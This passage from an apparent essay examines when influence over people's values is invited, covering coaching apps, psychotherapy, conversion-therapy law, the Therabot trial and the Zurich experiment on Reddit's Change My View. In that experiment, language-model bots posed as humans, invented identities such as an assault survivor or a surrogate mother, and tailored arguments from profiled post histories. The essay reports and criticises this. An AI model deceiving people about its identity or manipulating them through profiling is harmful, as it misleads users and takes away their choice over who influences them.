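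Leaving was also the simplest way to withdraw the invitation. Some users may have decided they preferred themselves as they were, and others probably got bored or busy, but we can't tell from the completion figures how many left for each reason. The study team planned to message anyone who had not actively used the app for three days, to ask whether something was wrong. This is sensible in a trial, but a company that sells coaching by the month could use the same message to wear down a user who wants to stop.

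Those who stayed had spent ten weeks watching their progress towards a goal on a dashboard before they rated themselves on that goal. This very likely affected their answers. After the coaching, people in the extraversion group agreed more strongly that they had an assertive personality, but their answers to the other three questions about assertiveness did not change. Olaru and colleagues suggest that these users understood the word "assertive" differently from the questionnaire's designers, or changed in ways the questionnaire did not cover. They may also have started describing themselves as the people they wanted to become.

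### Whether satisfaction shows that the change was good

*The effects of a personality intervention on satisfaction in 10 domains* (2023) reports evidence that users' self-rated satisfaction with their lives rose, and that the increases went along with changes in personality. This is better evidence that the coach helped than a high rating would be, because people are more likely to want to change a trait when they are dissatisfied with a related part of their life. If a man wanted to be more extraverted because he was lonely, and he is now less lonely, the change has helped with a problem his earlier self would have recognised.

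For people who chose less negative emotionality, satisfaction is much weaker evidence. A woman who has become less prone to anxiety and anger will probably think better of her job even if the job is as bad as ever. Her satisfaction shows that the app delivered what she asked for, but not whether she would have done better to stay angry and look for another job. Alice's soothing assistant satisfied her in much the same way. Unlike Alice, this woman asked to worry less, but she may still have asked for the wrong thing.

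PEACH did a fair amount to leave users free to decide, as the addiction researcher did, that the change was a mistake. It had them write down reasons to stay the same, and the researchers planned to ask them repeatedly how strongly they still held their goal. But a user who decided against the change in week four had little reason to continue to the final questionnaire, so the people who thought it was a mistake are the most likely to be missing from the results.

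### Coaches built on language models

A language model composes its replies as it goes, so its users can't know the means of influence as precisely as PEACH's users could. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested a career coach called Leon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They asked 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. One group did so in a conversation with Leon that averaged about 22 minutes. A second group answered a written questionnaire on similar topics before setting their goals, and a third got no help.

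Two weeks later, Leon's users reported more progress than people who had received no help, averaging 3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale. They did not report significantly more progress than the questionnaire group, which averaged 3.34. These figures come from the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned. Leon's users had been clearly more satisfied than the questionnaire group right after the session (*d* = 0.52), but the difference was no longer significant two weeks later. Their early satisfaction seems to have reflected how much they liked the conversation more than how much it helped.

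Leon's users also felt more accountable for their progress than the questionnaire group did, but they did not regard their goals as any more their own. Schimpf and colleagues think this sense of accountability is the main thing a conversation adds to written reflection. Many people hire a coach so that they have someone to answer to. But someone who wanted only help choosing goals might not expect to feel answerable to software afterwards, and might not have agreed to that if asked.

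Of the 107 Leon users in the analysis, 70 set at least one goal that was not about their career. Those 70 tended to see their goals as more their own than the other 37 did, though this finding was exploratory. A good human coach might well have steered users toward non-career goals too. Still, the users had come to set career goals, and it is unclear how often the other goals were their idea rather than Leon's.

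Leon's users wrote much more specific goals than the other groups. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), a randomised experiment with 543 people, also measured specificity. A specific goal makes it easier to check whether the coaching worked, but it can still be a bad goal. PEACH's users picked their targets from a fixed list before the coaching began, whereas Leon helped its users write the goals they later judged their progress against. To find out how far those goals were the users' own, someone would have to read the conversations and see who suggested what.

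## Psychotherapy: what clients ask for and what else changes

Unlike PEACH's users, people who start psychotherapy usually bring a complaint, such as panic attacks or low mood, and leave the therapist to work out what keeps it going. Suppose Daniel has panic attacks, mostly on Sundays before lunch with his parents. His therapist comes to think that the attacks depend on his belief that a good son never refuses his parents anything, and they spend many sessions on that belief. After six months the attacks have stopped. Daniel now sees his parents once a month and thinks that is plenty. He asked only for relief from panic, but he may not have been able to get it without changing his view of what sons owe their parents.

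Therapists once hoped to treat a client's complaint without changing the client's values. In *An Examination of the Role of Values in Counselling and Psychotherapy*, Dragan (1974) described how the profession had tried to keep counseling free of values and had come to doubt that anyone could stay objective. Clients may never hear about the values that affect their treatment, and so have no chance to object. In *Psykologers opplevelse av hvordan deres politiske verdier pavirker terapi* (2022), five Norwegian psychologists described how their political beliefs could affect what they thought of a client and which therapy they chose, but they found it unusual and even uncomfortable to discuss politics in a session. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

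### Clients who come to resemble their therapists

The best-known evidence that clients' values change in therapy comes from a small study that the psychologist David Rosenthal published in 1955. Before and after therapy, twelve patients with various diagnoses sorted statements about sex, aggression and authority by how much they agreed with them. Their therapists sorted the statements too. The patients who improved had moved towards their own therapist's moral views, and those who didn't improve tended to move away from them.

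Larry Beutler reviewed the later research in 1981 and concluded that convergence and improvement tend to go together, and that convergence was greater when client and therapist had started further apart. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a 1992 study by Kelly and Strupp found that some clients took on values like their therapist's even though the therapist was not trying to change them. The study also found that therapists' values affect how they see their clients and judge the outcome of treatment.

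That last finding creates a problem for the rest of this research. A therapist may well think a client is healthier for having come to share her views. In a 1990 review, Kelly found the link between convergence and improvement mainly where therapists had rated the improvement, as we would expect if some of them were partly rating how much the client agreed with them.

The larger movement that Beutler found among clients who began far from their therapists is also hard to interpret. People who give extreme answers on one occasion tend to give more ordinary ones on the next, even without therapy. Recovery could also bring clients closer to their therapists. A depressed woman may believe that she must never show anger, and drop the belief as her mood lifts. If her therapist holds the ordinary view that some anger is fine, their views will converge even if he never influenced hers. Researchers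 could check this by measuring whether clients move closer to their own therapist's values than to those of therapists they have never met. They would also need an untreated comparison group, which Rosenthal's study of twelve patients lacked. Therapists probably shift some clients' values, but these studies don't show how often or how far.

*Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion*, a preprint, makes the bolder claim that changing clients' values is integral to therapy. It draws on the "Gloria films" of 1965, in which three well-known therapists each interview the same divorced woman. Gloria asks one of them, Carl Rogers, whether learning the truth about her relationships with men would harm her young daughter. Rogers declines to answer and keeps bringing her back to her own feelings. This respects her judgment, but it also teaches her to look for answers in those feelings, whereas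 a priest might have taught her something quite different. Three interviews are weak evidence for a claim about all therapy, but they show why declining to give advice doesn't make a therapist neutral.

### What the client would have to agree to

The psychologist Alan Tjeltveit has written about this since the 1980s and cites Rosenthal's findings as a reason for concern. Tjeltveit (1999), in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, describes therapists' ethical influence on clients as extensive and often problematic. In an earlier article on "value conversion", he argued that it can reduce clients' freedom and violate the terms on which they entered therapy. He also argued that it can take therapists beyond their competence, since training in psychology doesn't qualify them to settle moral, religious or political questions. He was therefore more willing to accept influence on values that affect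 mental health, such as whether it is good to express one's feelings, than influence on a client's politics or faith.

What a son owes his parents is a moral question, but Daniel's answer to it was also giving him panic attacks. A therapist who refused to address it might have been unable to help him.

Informed consent is the obvious remedy, but it would have to cover much more than it usually does. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires therapists to tell clients early on about matters such as the likely course of treatment, the fees and the limits of confidentiality. Daniel would also need to know that clients' values sometimes move towards their therapist's without either of them intending it, which his therapist could tell him in a sentence. It would be harder for her to tell him which of her own convictions bear on his complaint, and that a therapist with different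 convictions might treat it differently. This is partly because in the first session she doesn't yet know that his parents matter, and partly because people are poor at listing their own assumptions.

Daniel can't describe the change in advance either. He knows he wants the attacks to stop, but if he could already imagine being content with one visit a month, he might not need therapy. The usual reply is that consent to therapy is continuous. Therapist and client review the goals as they go, and the client can object or leave at any point.

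Renewing consent works well for methods but less well for values. If Daniel hates the breathing exercises, he will know by week three and can say so. But by month five he already holds some of the new values when he renews his consent, so a review then mostly records whether he likes how he has changed.

The timing of the question makes a large difference. When Daniel's therapist first suspects that his panic depends on his sense of duty, she can tell him so and ask whether he wants to examine it. He would then decide while he still has the old belief and knows that therapy might change it. She could also ask him at the outset what he would be sorry to lose. If he had said that he didn't want to grow apart from his parents, he would later have to explain why that no longer worried him, though he might have an excellent explanation.

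### Drawing out a wish to change

Some clients haven't decided whether they want to change. A man whose wife has sent him to talk about his drinking may want both to cut down and to be left alone. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people like him. The counselor first builds a working relationship with the client and agrees with him on what they will talk about. She then asks questions that lead him to give his own reasons for changing, and they make a plan only once he seems ready.

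In motivational interviewing, the counselor deliberately asks questions that draw out a client's reasons for change. She might ask a client how important it is to him to drink less, on a scale from zero to ten. If he answers four, she asks why he didn't choose a lower number. To answer, he has to give reasons for cutting down. Asking why he didn't choose nine would draw out reasons to carry on drinking. Miller and Rollnick call the first kind of reply "change talk", and they teach counselors to encourage it because people tend to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

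Counselors can produce change talk more or less at will. In a 2010 experiment, Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers had interviewers talk with students about drinking, alternating within each conversation between trying to draw out change talk and neutrally exploring what led to the drinking and what followed from it. The students voiced more change talk when the interviewers tried to draw it out.

The counselor probably only collected reasons the students already had, which makes this method different from telling someone to stop drinking. But an undecided person has reasons on both sides, and a conversation that collects only one set can decide the outcome without adding anything new. Miller and Rollnick recognize this danger and advise counselors to stay neutral on choices where they should not prefer an outcome, such as whether to donate a kidney. They also warn against using the method where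 the counselor or her employer stands to gain. Miller and Gary Rose later argued that asking undecided people to list the pros and cons evenly tends to weaken their commitment to change. If so, PEACH's exercise of that kind was somewhat less persuasive but fairer to both sides.

A wish was probably planted rather than drawn out if it would not survive an even-handed conversation with someone else. If the drinker still wants to cut down after a friend has asked him what he enjoys about drinking, the wish was plausibly his own. Joan's plea to her chatbot looks much worse by this test. The chatbot never asked what she liked about her work, she had never agreed to discuss her ambition, and it stood to gain from her request. If a colleague had asked her about the job in March, she might have described it very differently.

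### When the pressure comes from elsewhere

A client can also arrive with a firm request that other people have shaped. A young man from a strict religious family may ask a therapist to stop him being attracted to men, after years of hearing that he would lose his family and his faith over such feelings. If the therapist had no part in that pressure, his isn't an induced request. But the psychologist Gerald Davison argued in the 1970s that therapists as a group did have a part in it, because offering the treatment helped confirm the belief that sent people to them, that homosexuality was something to cure. He proposed that therapists stop offering the treatment, even to clients who asked for it.

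The evidence on outcomes gives a more direct reason to refuse conversion therapy. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson set out much of it in her dissent in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The American Psychological Association found no empirical evidence that any therapy in childhood can alter a person's adult same-sex orientation. People who had undergone conversion therapy reported depression, self-hatred, suicidal thoughts and a loss of faith, among other harms. Some reported benefits at first and harm only later.

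We can't tell from these reports how common the harm is. Few studies have compared people who had the treatment with similar people who did not, and distress may lead people to seek treatment as well as result from it. The case is stronger that the treatment fails to change whom people are attracted to. The best-known evidence that it can was a 2003 study by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who interviewed 200 people who said that therapy or religious programs had made them more heterosexual. Most gave detailed accounts of a change. In 2012 Spitzer apologized for the study because he had no way of knowing whether their accounts were true. His subjects had often gone to great lengths to change and belonged to communities that expected the effort to work, so they had strong reasons to believe, or at least to say, that it had.

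Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1322* (2026) names eight national professional bodies that consider conversion therapy harmful and ineffective, including the American Medical Association, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association. The American Psychological Association's 2009 task force also considered clients who ask for it. The task force held that a therapist who simply complies does not serve the client's self-determination by doing so, and may be failing to look for something that would help. Therapists can explore the conflict between a client's faith and feelings, and help the client decide how to live, without promising to change the feelings. A doctor who declines to prescribe a useless drug is in much the same position, because a patient's request gives permission to help but doesn't make the treatment work.

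Such treatment can stray far from what brought the client in. Jackson's dissent includes the account of Mathew Shurka, who as a boy received therapy intended to change his sexual orientation. He says the therapists eventually decided that his mother was the cause and told him to avoid speaking to her. He had almost no contact with her for three years.

The argument from client choice starts from the same principle that troubled Tjeltveit. Some clients consider their faith more central to who they are than their attractions. A therapist who will help these clients accept their attractions, but won't help them try to reduce those attractions, appears to be deciding for them which part of themselves should give way. Kaley Chiles, the counselor who challenged Colorado's ban, told the courts that she never begins with a predetermined goal. Some of her clients, including minors, are content with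 their sexuality and want help with something else. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions, and she helps them only through conversation.

This argument would be very strong if the treatment worked. Since it doesn't, the best version of the argument appeals to respect for clients' choices. Adults are entitled to spend their time on unpromising projects, and a client who has heard the evidence and still wants to try isn't obviously wronged by a counselor who agrees. The argument is weaker for minors, whose parents often choose the therapist and may be the source of the pressure.

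### The law after *Chiles v. Salazar*

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Chiles, 8 to 1, on March 31, 2026. Colorado allowed counselors to support a young client's exploration of identity or gender transition, but forbade them to say anything intended to change the client's orientation or gender identity. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the ban favored one viewpoint over another when applied to a counselor who only talks. Courts must therefore apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Jackson replied that the state was regulating a medical treatment and that the restriction on speech was incidental.

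The majority did not find that conversion therapy is safe or effective, and Chiles had not objected to bans on physical methods such as electric shocks. Gorsuch mainly worried about letting the state enforce professional opinion. He noted that the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, and that under Colorado's reasoning, courts would probably have upheld a law of that era against affirming gay clients. A profession's consensus can be wrong for decades, even though it seems useful as an uninfluenced evaluator because no single therapist can change it.

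Gorsuch wrote of "consenting clients" and observed that Colorado, unlike malpractice law in some cases, gave them no way to agree to nonstandard care. But the case concerned the counselor's right to speak. A law that favors one viewpoint would presumably be just as suspect if the counselor had raised the subject herself, so the ruling offers little guidance on how much a client's request should count. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, criticizes the Court for giving little attention to the fact that the law covered only minors.

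Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but suggested that a law restricting what counselors say without taking sides would be a harder case. Colorado's replacement law, in force since July 1, seems written with this in mind. It defines conversion therapy as treatment that seeks to direct a patient toward any "predetermined" sexual orientation or gender identity, or to reduce attraction to people of a particular sex. It also drops the explicit permission to assist with gender transition. Chiles could argue that nothing is predetermined when the client picks the goal, but the clause about reducing attraction still appears to cover her work.

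The new law also lets patients sue therapists for injuries from such treatment at any time during the patient's life. The legislature reasoned that the harm often takes years or decades to appear, and that former patients frequently don't recognize it as harm or connect it with the therapy until much later. The act doesn't make the patient's own request a defense. It thus gives very little weight to a patient's early gratitude, which fits the reports of people who felt helped at first. The danger is that people can use such a rule to dismiss any satisfied patient as someone who hasn't noticed the damage yet. The rule is easier to justify here because there is separate evidence that the treatment fails.

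The law is unsettled elsewhere. Before the ruling, 26 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) had banned healthcare providers from the practice (Ex-Gay Watch, *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). On June 2 a judge approved an agreed order stopping Colorado from enforcing its old law against Chiles's talk therapy, and The Gazette (2026) reported that the two sides would negotiate over the new one. At the end of July, Pluta (2026) reported in *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban* that Michigan would stop enforcing its ban. A federal appeals court revived a challenge to restrictions in and around Kansas City (Gryboski, *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*, 2026). In October two counselors sued Lincoln, Nebraska, over a similar ordinance (Christianity Daily, *Christian Therapists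 Challenge Nebraska City’s Conversion Therapy Ban Over Free Speech Rights*).

### Therapy from a chatbot

Language models can now hold the kind of conversation that Daniel had with his therapist. Researchers at Dartmouth College built a chatbot called Therabot and trained it on therapy dialogues that experts helped write. In a trial published in March 2025, they randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among users with anxiety, and both groups improved more than the people on the waiting list. Users spent about six hours with Therabot in total and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

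The researchers measured symptoms, use, satisfaction and the therapeutic relationship. None of these measures would have detected a change in what users thought about family, work or religion. This omission is normal for a first trial of a treatment, and studies of human therapists rarely measure such changes either. But a strong relationship with a therapist could plausibly lead to the changes that Rosenthal described, so the high relationship ratings are a reason to look for them.

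A trial like this could test for them more cheaply and rigorously than Rosenthal could. Users and people on the waiting list would fill in a questionnaire about their values at the start and the end. The waiting list would provide the comparison group, free of the chatbot's influence, that his study lacked. Researchers could also ask the chatbot the same questions, as often as they liked, and see whether users had moved towards its answers.

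Even a small effect would matter more with an AI model than with human therapists. Therapists disagree about what sons owe their parents, so any influence they have moves their clients in different directions. A single model with a million users may move them all in the same direction. The European Union bans manipulative AI but makes an exception for psychological treatment, so much depends on what patients have agreed to. A developer that had run the questionnaire could at least tell new users which of their opinions were likely to shift and in which direction, which Daniel's therapist could not have done for him.

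## Reddit's Change My View: persuasion invited from people, delivered by AI

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran an experiment on Reddit's Change My View, a forum where people ask strangers to argue them out of their opinions. Some of the replies came from language models posing as human users. The researchers later described the setting as ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against views they hold. The users had asked for persuasion, but from other people. Nobody had told them about the study, and unlike Therabot's users, they did not know they were talking to software.

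### How the forum works

The forum r/ChangeMyView had about 3.8 million members. According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), members post an opinion that they accept may be wrong or want help changing, and readers argue for the other side. When a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awarded it a "delta" (Δ) and explains how and why their view changed. In one thread, a poster argued that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. A commenter replied that colleagues would resent the difference and pupils would soon work out which subjects mattered. The poster admitted to having ignored these factors, thanked the commenter for raising them and awarded a delta.

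Topics on Change My View range from policy to morality and the existence of God, according to *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022). The bots argued about whether pit bulls are aggressive because of their breed or their owners, which is mostly a factual question, so someone who changes their answer changes a belief rather than a preference. They also argued about whether the law should allow paid surrogacy, which depends partly on what a person values.

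### What the researchers did

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a "generic" reply, the language model was given only the post. For a "personalized" reply, a second model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system produced sixteen candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a delay, usually around 15 minutes, so that it would not look automated. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

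The Decoder reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. One bot claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another to have worked as a surrogate mother, while others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released, and found that 42.9 percent claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity. The researchers' instructions had permitted this. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reported that a planned prompt forbade lying about facts and real events but let the model make up a persona with past experiences. It is hard to see how a model could follow both instructions, since making up a past experience means lying about an event.

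In the draft, 18 percent of the personalized replies earned a delta, compared with 17 percent of the generic replies and 9 percent of those from the third model. The rate for human commenters was about 3 percent. The personalized replies did better than 98 percent of the forum's experts, whom the researchers defined as active users with at least 30 earlier deltas.

These figures probably overstate the bots' success. They cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the bots answered, because the researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum. If people who delete their posts seldom award deltas, this raised the bots' rate. The researchers do not say whether they treated the human figures the same way. Willison also argues that human commenters who stick to the truth are at a disadvantage against anyone who can invent a life story to suit the argument. The bots' advantage may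 therefore be due as much to lying as to AI.

Better evidence that AI can out-argue people comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared AI systems with people including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and found the AI reliably more persuasive. They attribute its advantage to delivering more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie an AI limited to human speeds and message lengths. The Reddit bots waited before replying and typically wrote a little over 200 words, so they had less of an advantage in speed and volume. That makes it more likely that the invented identities, or the choice among sixteen drafts, accounted for some of their success.

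### The complaint and the defence

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after collecting their data. A moderator told The Atlantic, in *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), that the team seemed surprised by the hostile response. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. When the researchers refused, the moderators announced the experiment to the forum on April 26, 2025.

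The moderators complained that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, impersonated vulnerable people, and profiled users to manipulate them. They also rejected the claim that there was no other way to study the subject, telling members that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone there. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, said in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) that he felt violated. He had valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", though he also thought the researchers had meant well.

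The researchers replied that asking for consent was impractical because people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them, and a real propagandist would give no warning. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the rules, and pointed out that their 10 to 15 comments a day were a tiny part of the forum's traffic. They also said the university's ethics committee had approved their approach.

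The university's committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. It gave the team non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university at first told the moderators that the project yielded important insights at minimal risk, and it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It later told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible.

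Reddit banned the accounts, threatened legal action and improved its tools for detecting similar activity. No result of its legal demands seems to be public. The researchers eventually apologized, dropped the paper and stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments of this kind. The forum's rules already prohibited what the researchers did.

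### An open invitation can still exclude someone

Unlike Ruth, who invited one coach, a poster on r/ChangeMyView invites replies from millions of strangers. Such an invitation can still exclude some repliers, just as a village meeting can be open to all residents but not to outsiders. The forum's rule limited its members' invitations to people, or at least to people and openly declared AI. Posters who had never read the rule or thought about AI presumably had people in mind too. The bots' influence was therefore imposed, even though each poster had publicly asked to be influenced.

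Posters can have sensible reasons to prefer hearing from people, even if an argument is equally good whoever makes it. We can ask a person why she believes what she says, and we might change her mind in return. The bots argued against whatever view the poster happened to hold, and would have argued for that view if the poster had opposed it. Some human commenters do that too, for the sake of debate, but they can admit it if someone asks. These differences don't affect whether an argument is right. If unequal pay would make teachers resent each other, it would do so whether a person or a language model pointed it out. A poster who wanted only the strongest case against their view might even prefer a model, but that poster could have asked a chatbot instead of going to a forum where people talk to each other.

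The bots' invented identities were a separate fault from the use of AI, since a human commenter could have lied in the same way. The lies let the bots act on an invitation meant for someone else. They did not induce the invitation, because the posters had written their requests before any bot replied. A salesman who poses as a surgeon to get a patient's consent, by contrast, uses a lie to obtain the invitation itself.

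A lie about identity spoils the invitation when the person would have refused the influence, or given it much less weight, had they known the truth. Some false details don't meet this test. Most people on Reddit use made-up names, and a poster who awards a delta to "flippitjiBBer" isn't relying on the name. A bot that invents a home town to sound friendly has also done something minor, but one that claims to have been a surrogate mother while arguing about surrogacy has given false evidence on the point in dispute.

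The lies may also have harmed people who had not invited persuasion. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), objected that the bots misrepresented the marginalized groups they impersonated. A poster who forgave the researchers could not do so on behalf of people in those groups, such as rape survivors.

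### Profiling and experimenting

A human commenter can also read a stranger's old public posts before replying, but the researchers went further by using software to profile people systematically and fit the argument to each person. Posting on the forum invites reasons to doubt an opinion, but it doesn't obviously invite someone to work out the poster's ethnicity and politics and choose the reasons accordingly. This breaches the limit on means, and would even if every word of the resulting comment were true.

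The researchers' prompt falsely told the model that users had given informed consent and donated their data, apparently because they anticipated that it might raise concerns. Replies personalized through profiling did only about one percentage point better than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The posters' complaint did not depend on whether the profiling worked.

A fourth fault was experimenting on posters without their consent, which would have been wrong even if human volunteers had written honest comments under their own names. A poster who asks for arguments has not agreed to have her reaction counted in an experiment. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that researchers may do without consent only if the risk is low, no other scientific method can answer the question,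 and the knowledge is worth it. Afterwards, they must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as researchers would ask a school before studying its pupils. She thought the study probably was not low-risk, because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

The researchers used "impractical" in their defence to describe two different problems. Telling posters which replies came from AI would have ruined a test of how people respond when they don't know, but asking the moderators would not have, because they could have agreed in secret. The moderators have said they would have declined, which would have been inconvenient for the researchers but doesn't mean permission was impossible to seek.

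Other methods get closer to real life than the researchers acknowledged, although none fully replaces their experiment. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), AI wrote replies to old forum posts, and crowdworkers overwhelmingly preferred these to human comments that had changed the posters' minds. But the crowdworkers had not held the opinions in question. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that places invented posts inside the real Reddit interface and keeps participants' responses from reaching the site. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports a study that used this tool with consenting participants, who learned only later what the hypotheses were and that the posts were fake. The study still deceived them, but they knew they were taking part in one.

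The Zurich team was right that realism matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned some participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Brief experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people will be influenced in everyday use. The r/ChangeMyView results may also exaggerate it, regardless of labels or secrecy, because the posters had asked someone to persuade them and most people using a chatbot haven't.

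### If the bots had carried a label

If every comment had begun with a clear statement that AI wrote it, a poster could have ignored the comment, or replied and so accepted an arguer they had not originally invited. The label would largely have fixed the first fault, at least for posters who chose to engage. The moderators could still have objected that they ran a forum for people, because a poster cannot invite AI on the moderators' behalf.

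Labelling the comments as AI would have made many of the invented identities absurd, but would not have prevented them. Willison recalls that a Meta bot in Facebook groups, clearly labelled as AI, once claimed to have a child in a New York school programme. Some readers would laugh at this, while others might assume that the model was passing on a real parent's experience. The profiling would also have continued, and the label would not have revealed that the software had read a user's last hundred posts before replying.

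Labeling the accounts as AI would still have left their research purpose undisclosed. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave awards to Reddit users from accounts that presented themselves as either human or automated. Users could see that the automated accounts were bots, but the researchers had not asked them to take part in an experiment. Giving someone an award is much milder than arguing about their trauma, but the experiment shows that researchers can disclose that an account is a bot without disclosing what it is for.

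Labeling the arguments as AI-written might not have made them less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95 percent of participants believed labels that identified the author of a policy message as a person or an AI, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far the message changed their attitudes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot. Participants' attitudes moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

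Almost everyone in that experiment already knew that they were talking to AI, so they learned little from the label. Posters on r/ChangeMyView would have learned it from a label. They already expected attempts to persuade them, because they had asked for them. The profiling, the persona and the study would have surprised them, and disclosing these might well have put them off. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone can't deal with systems that manufacture credibility in this way, and want independent audits of how they do it.

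Even if labeling arguments as AI-written made them no less persuasive, it would let people decide not to read them. Participants in these experiments had to read the message or talk to the chatbot for a while, but a forum user can skip a labeled comment. The purpose of an invitation is mainly to give people this choice over who influences them.

### What the 137 deltas are worth

A delta is an unusually good record of retrospective approval because the poster awards it voluntarily and has to explain what changed. However, *Change My View?* (2026) notes that it is a yes-or-no signal from one person, which misses smaller shifts. It can also overstate a change, since some posters award one for a consideration they had overlooked while keeping most of their opinion. Nobody checks whether the poster still holds the new view a month later.

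Because the recipients of the bots' arguments were mistaken about who had persuaded them, a poster's explanation for awarding a delta matters more than the delta itself. If she wrote that she had not thought about resentment between colleagues, her reason still holds after she learns that a language model supplied it. If she wrote that hearing from a surrogate mother had moved her, that reason no longer holds, because there was no surrogate mother. Many cases will be mixed, since Jaidka and Ahmed's classifier found appeals to outside sources in about 75 percent of the comments and appeals to personal experience in about 65 percent, which means at least about 40 percent contained both.

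It also matters whether the delta marks a new belief or a new value. If a man came to believe that owners are to blame for aggressive dogs, he can look up the evidence to see whether the bot misled him. A woman who came to care more about a surrogate's freedom to choose, and less about the risk of exploitation, can't check the change this way. She may still weigh the two differently after discarding the false story, and like Ruth she would be judging the change by her new standard.

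A disguised persuader also has most to gain from the values it expresses. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) examined older forum posts on social, moral and political subjects and linked successful persuasion to a match between the values that poster and commenter expressed. This is only an association, but it fits the common experience that people listen more readily to those who seem to share their values. A value expressed by a human commenter is some evidence that she holds it, whereas a bot that has profiled the poster can express whichever values are likely to persuade.

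The researchers could have made the deltas much more informative by contacting each poster after the study, explaining who had written the comment and how, and asking whether they would keep the delta. Some posters would have been too angry to reconsider the argument fairly, and some would have kept the delta out of pride. But if a poster had learned that the surrogate was invented, which was a good reason to take the delta back, and had still kept it, that decision would have been better evidence than any of the original 137 deltas.

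## Claude users who ask to be told what to do

People on r/ChangeMyView asked for influence without knowing who would supply it. People who use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, know that they are talking to software, and some ask it to judge their partners, write their messages or give them orders. If a request were enough to make influence acceptable, these conversations would be hard to object to.

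*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Beliefs, judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The researchers could rarely tell from transcripts what someone's values were, so they mostly measured potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that his relatives are spying on him. They also looked for users who left moral judgments to Claude, such as whether they were good people, and for users who let it make or carry out decisions that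 mattered to them, such as what to write to a former partner.

Only the measure of value judgments concerns preferences directly. A person can believe something false, or send a message that Claude wrote, and still want the same things as before. But Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects compound. Someone who keeps acting on judgments that aren't their own may end up with a life that reflects those judgments, without noticing how it happened.

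One Claude model filtered out conversations where the user meant harm or where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, occasionally asking Claude's opinion counted as mild, regularly treating Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong as moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgment as severe.

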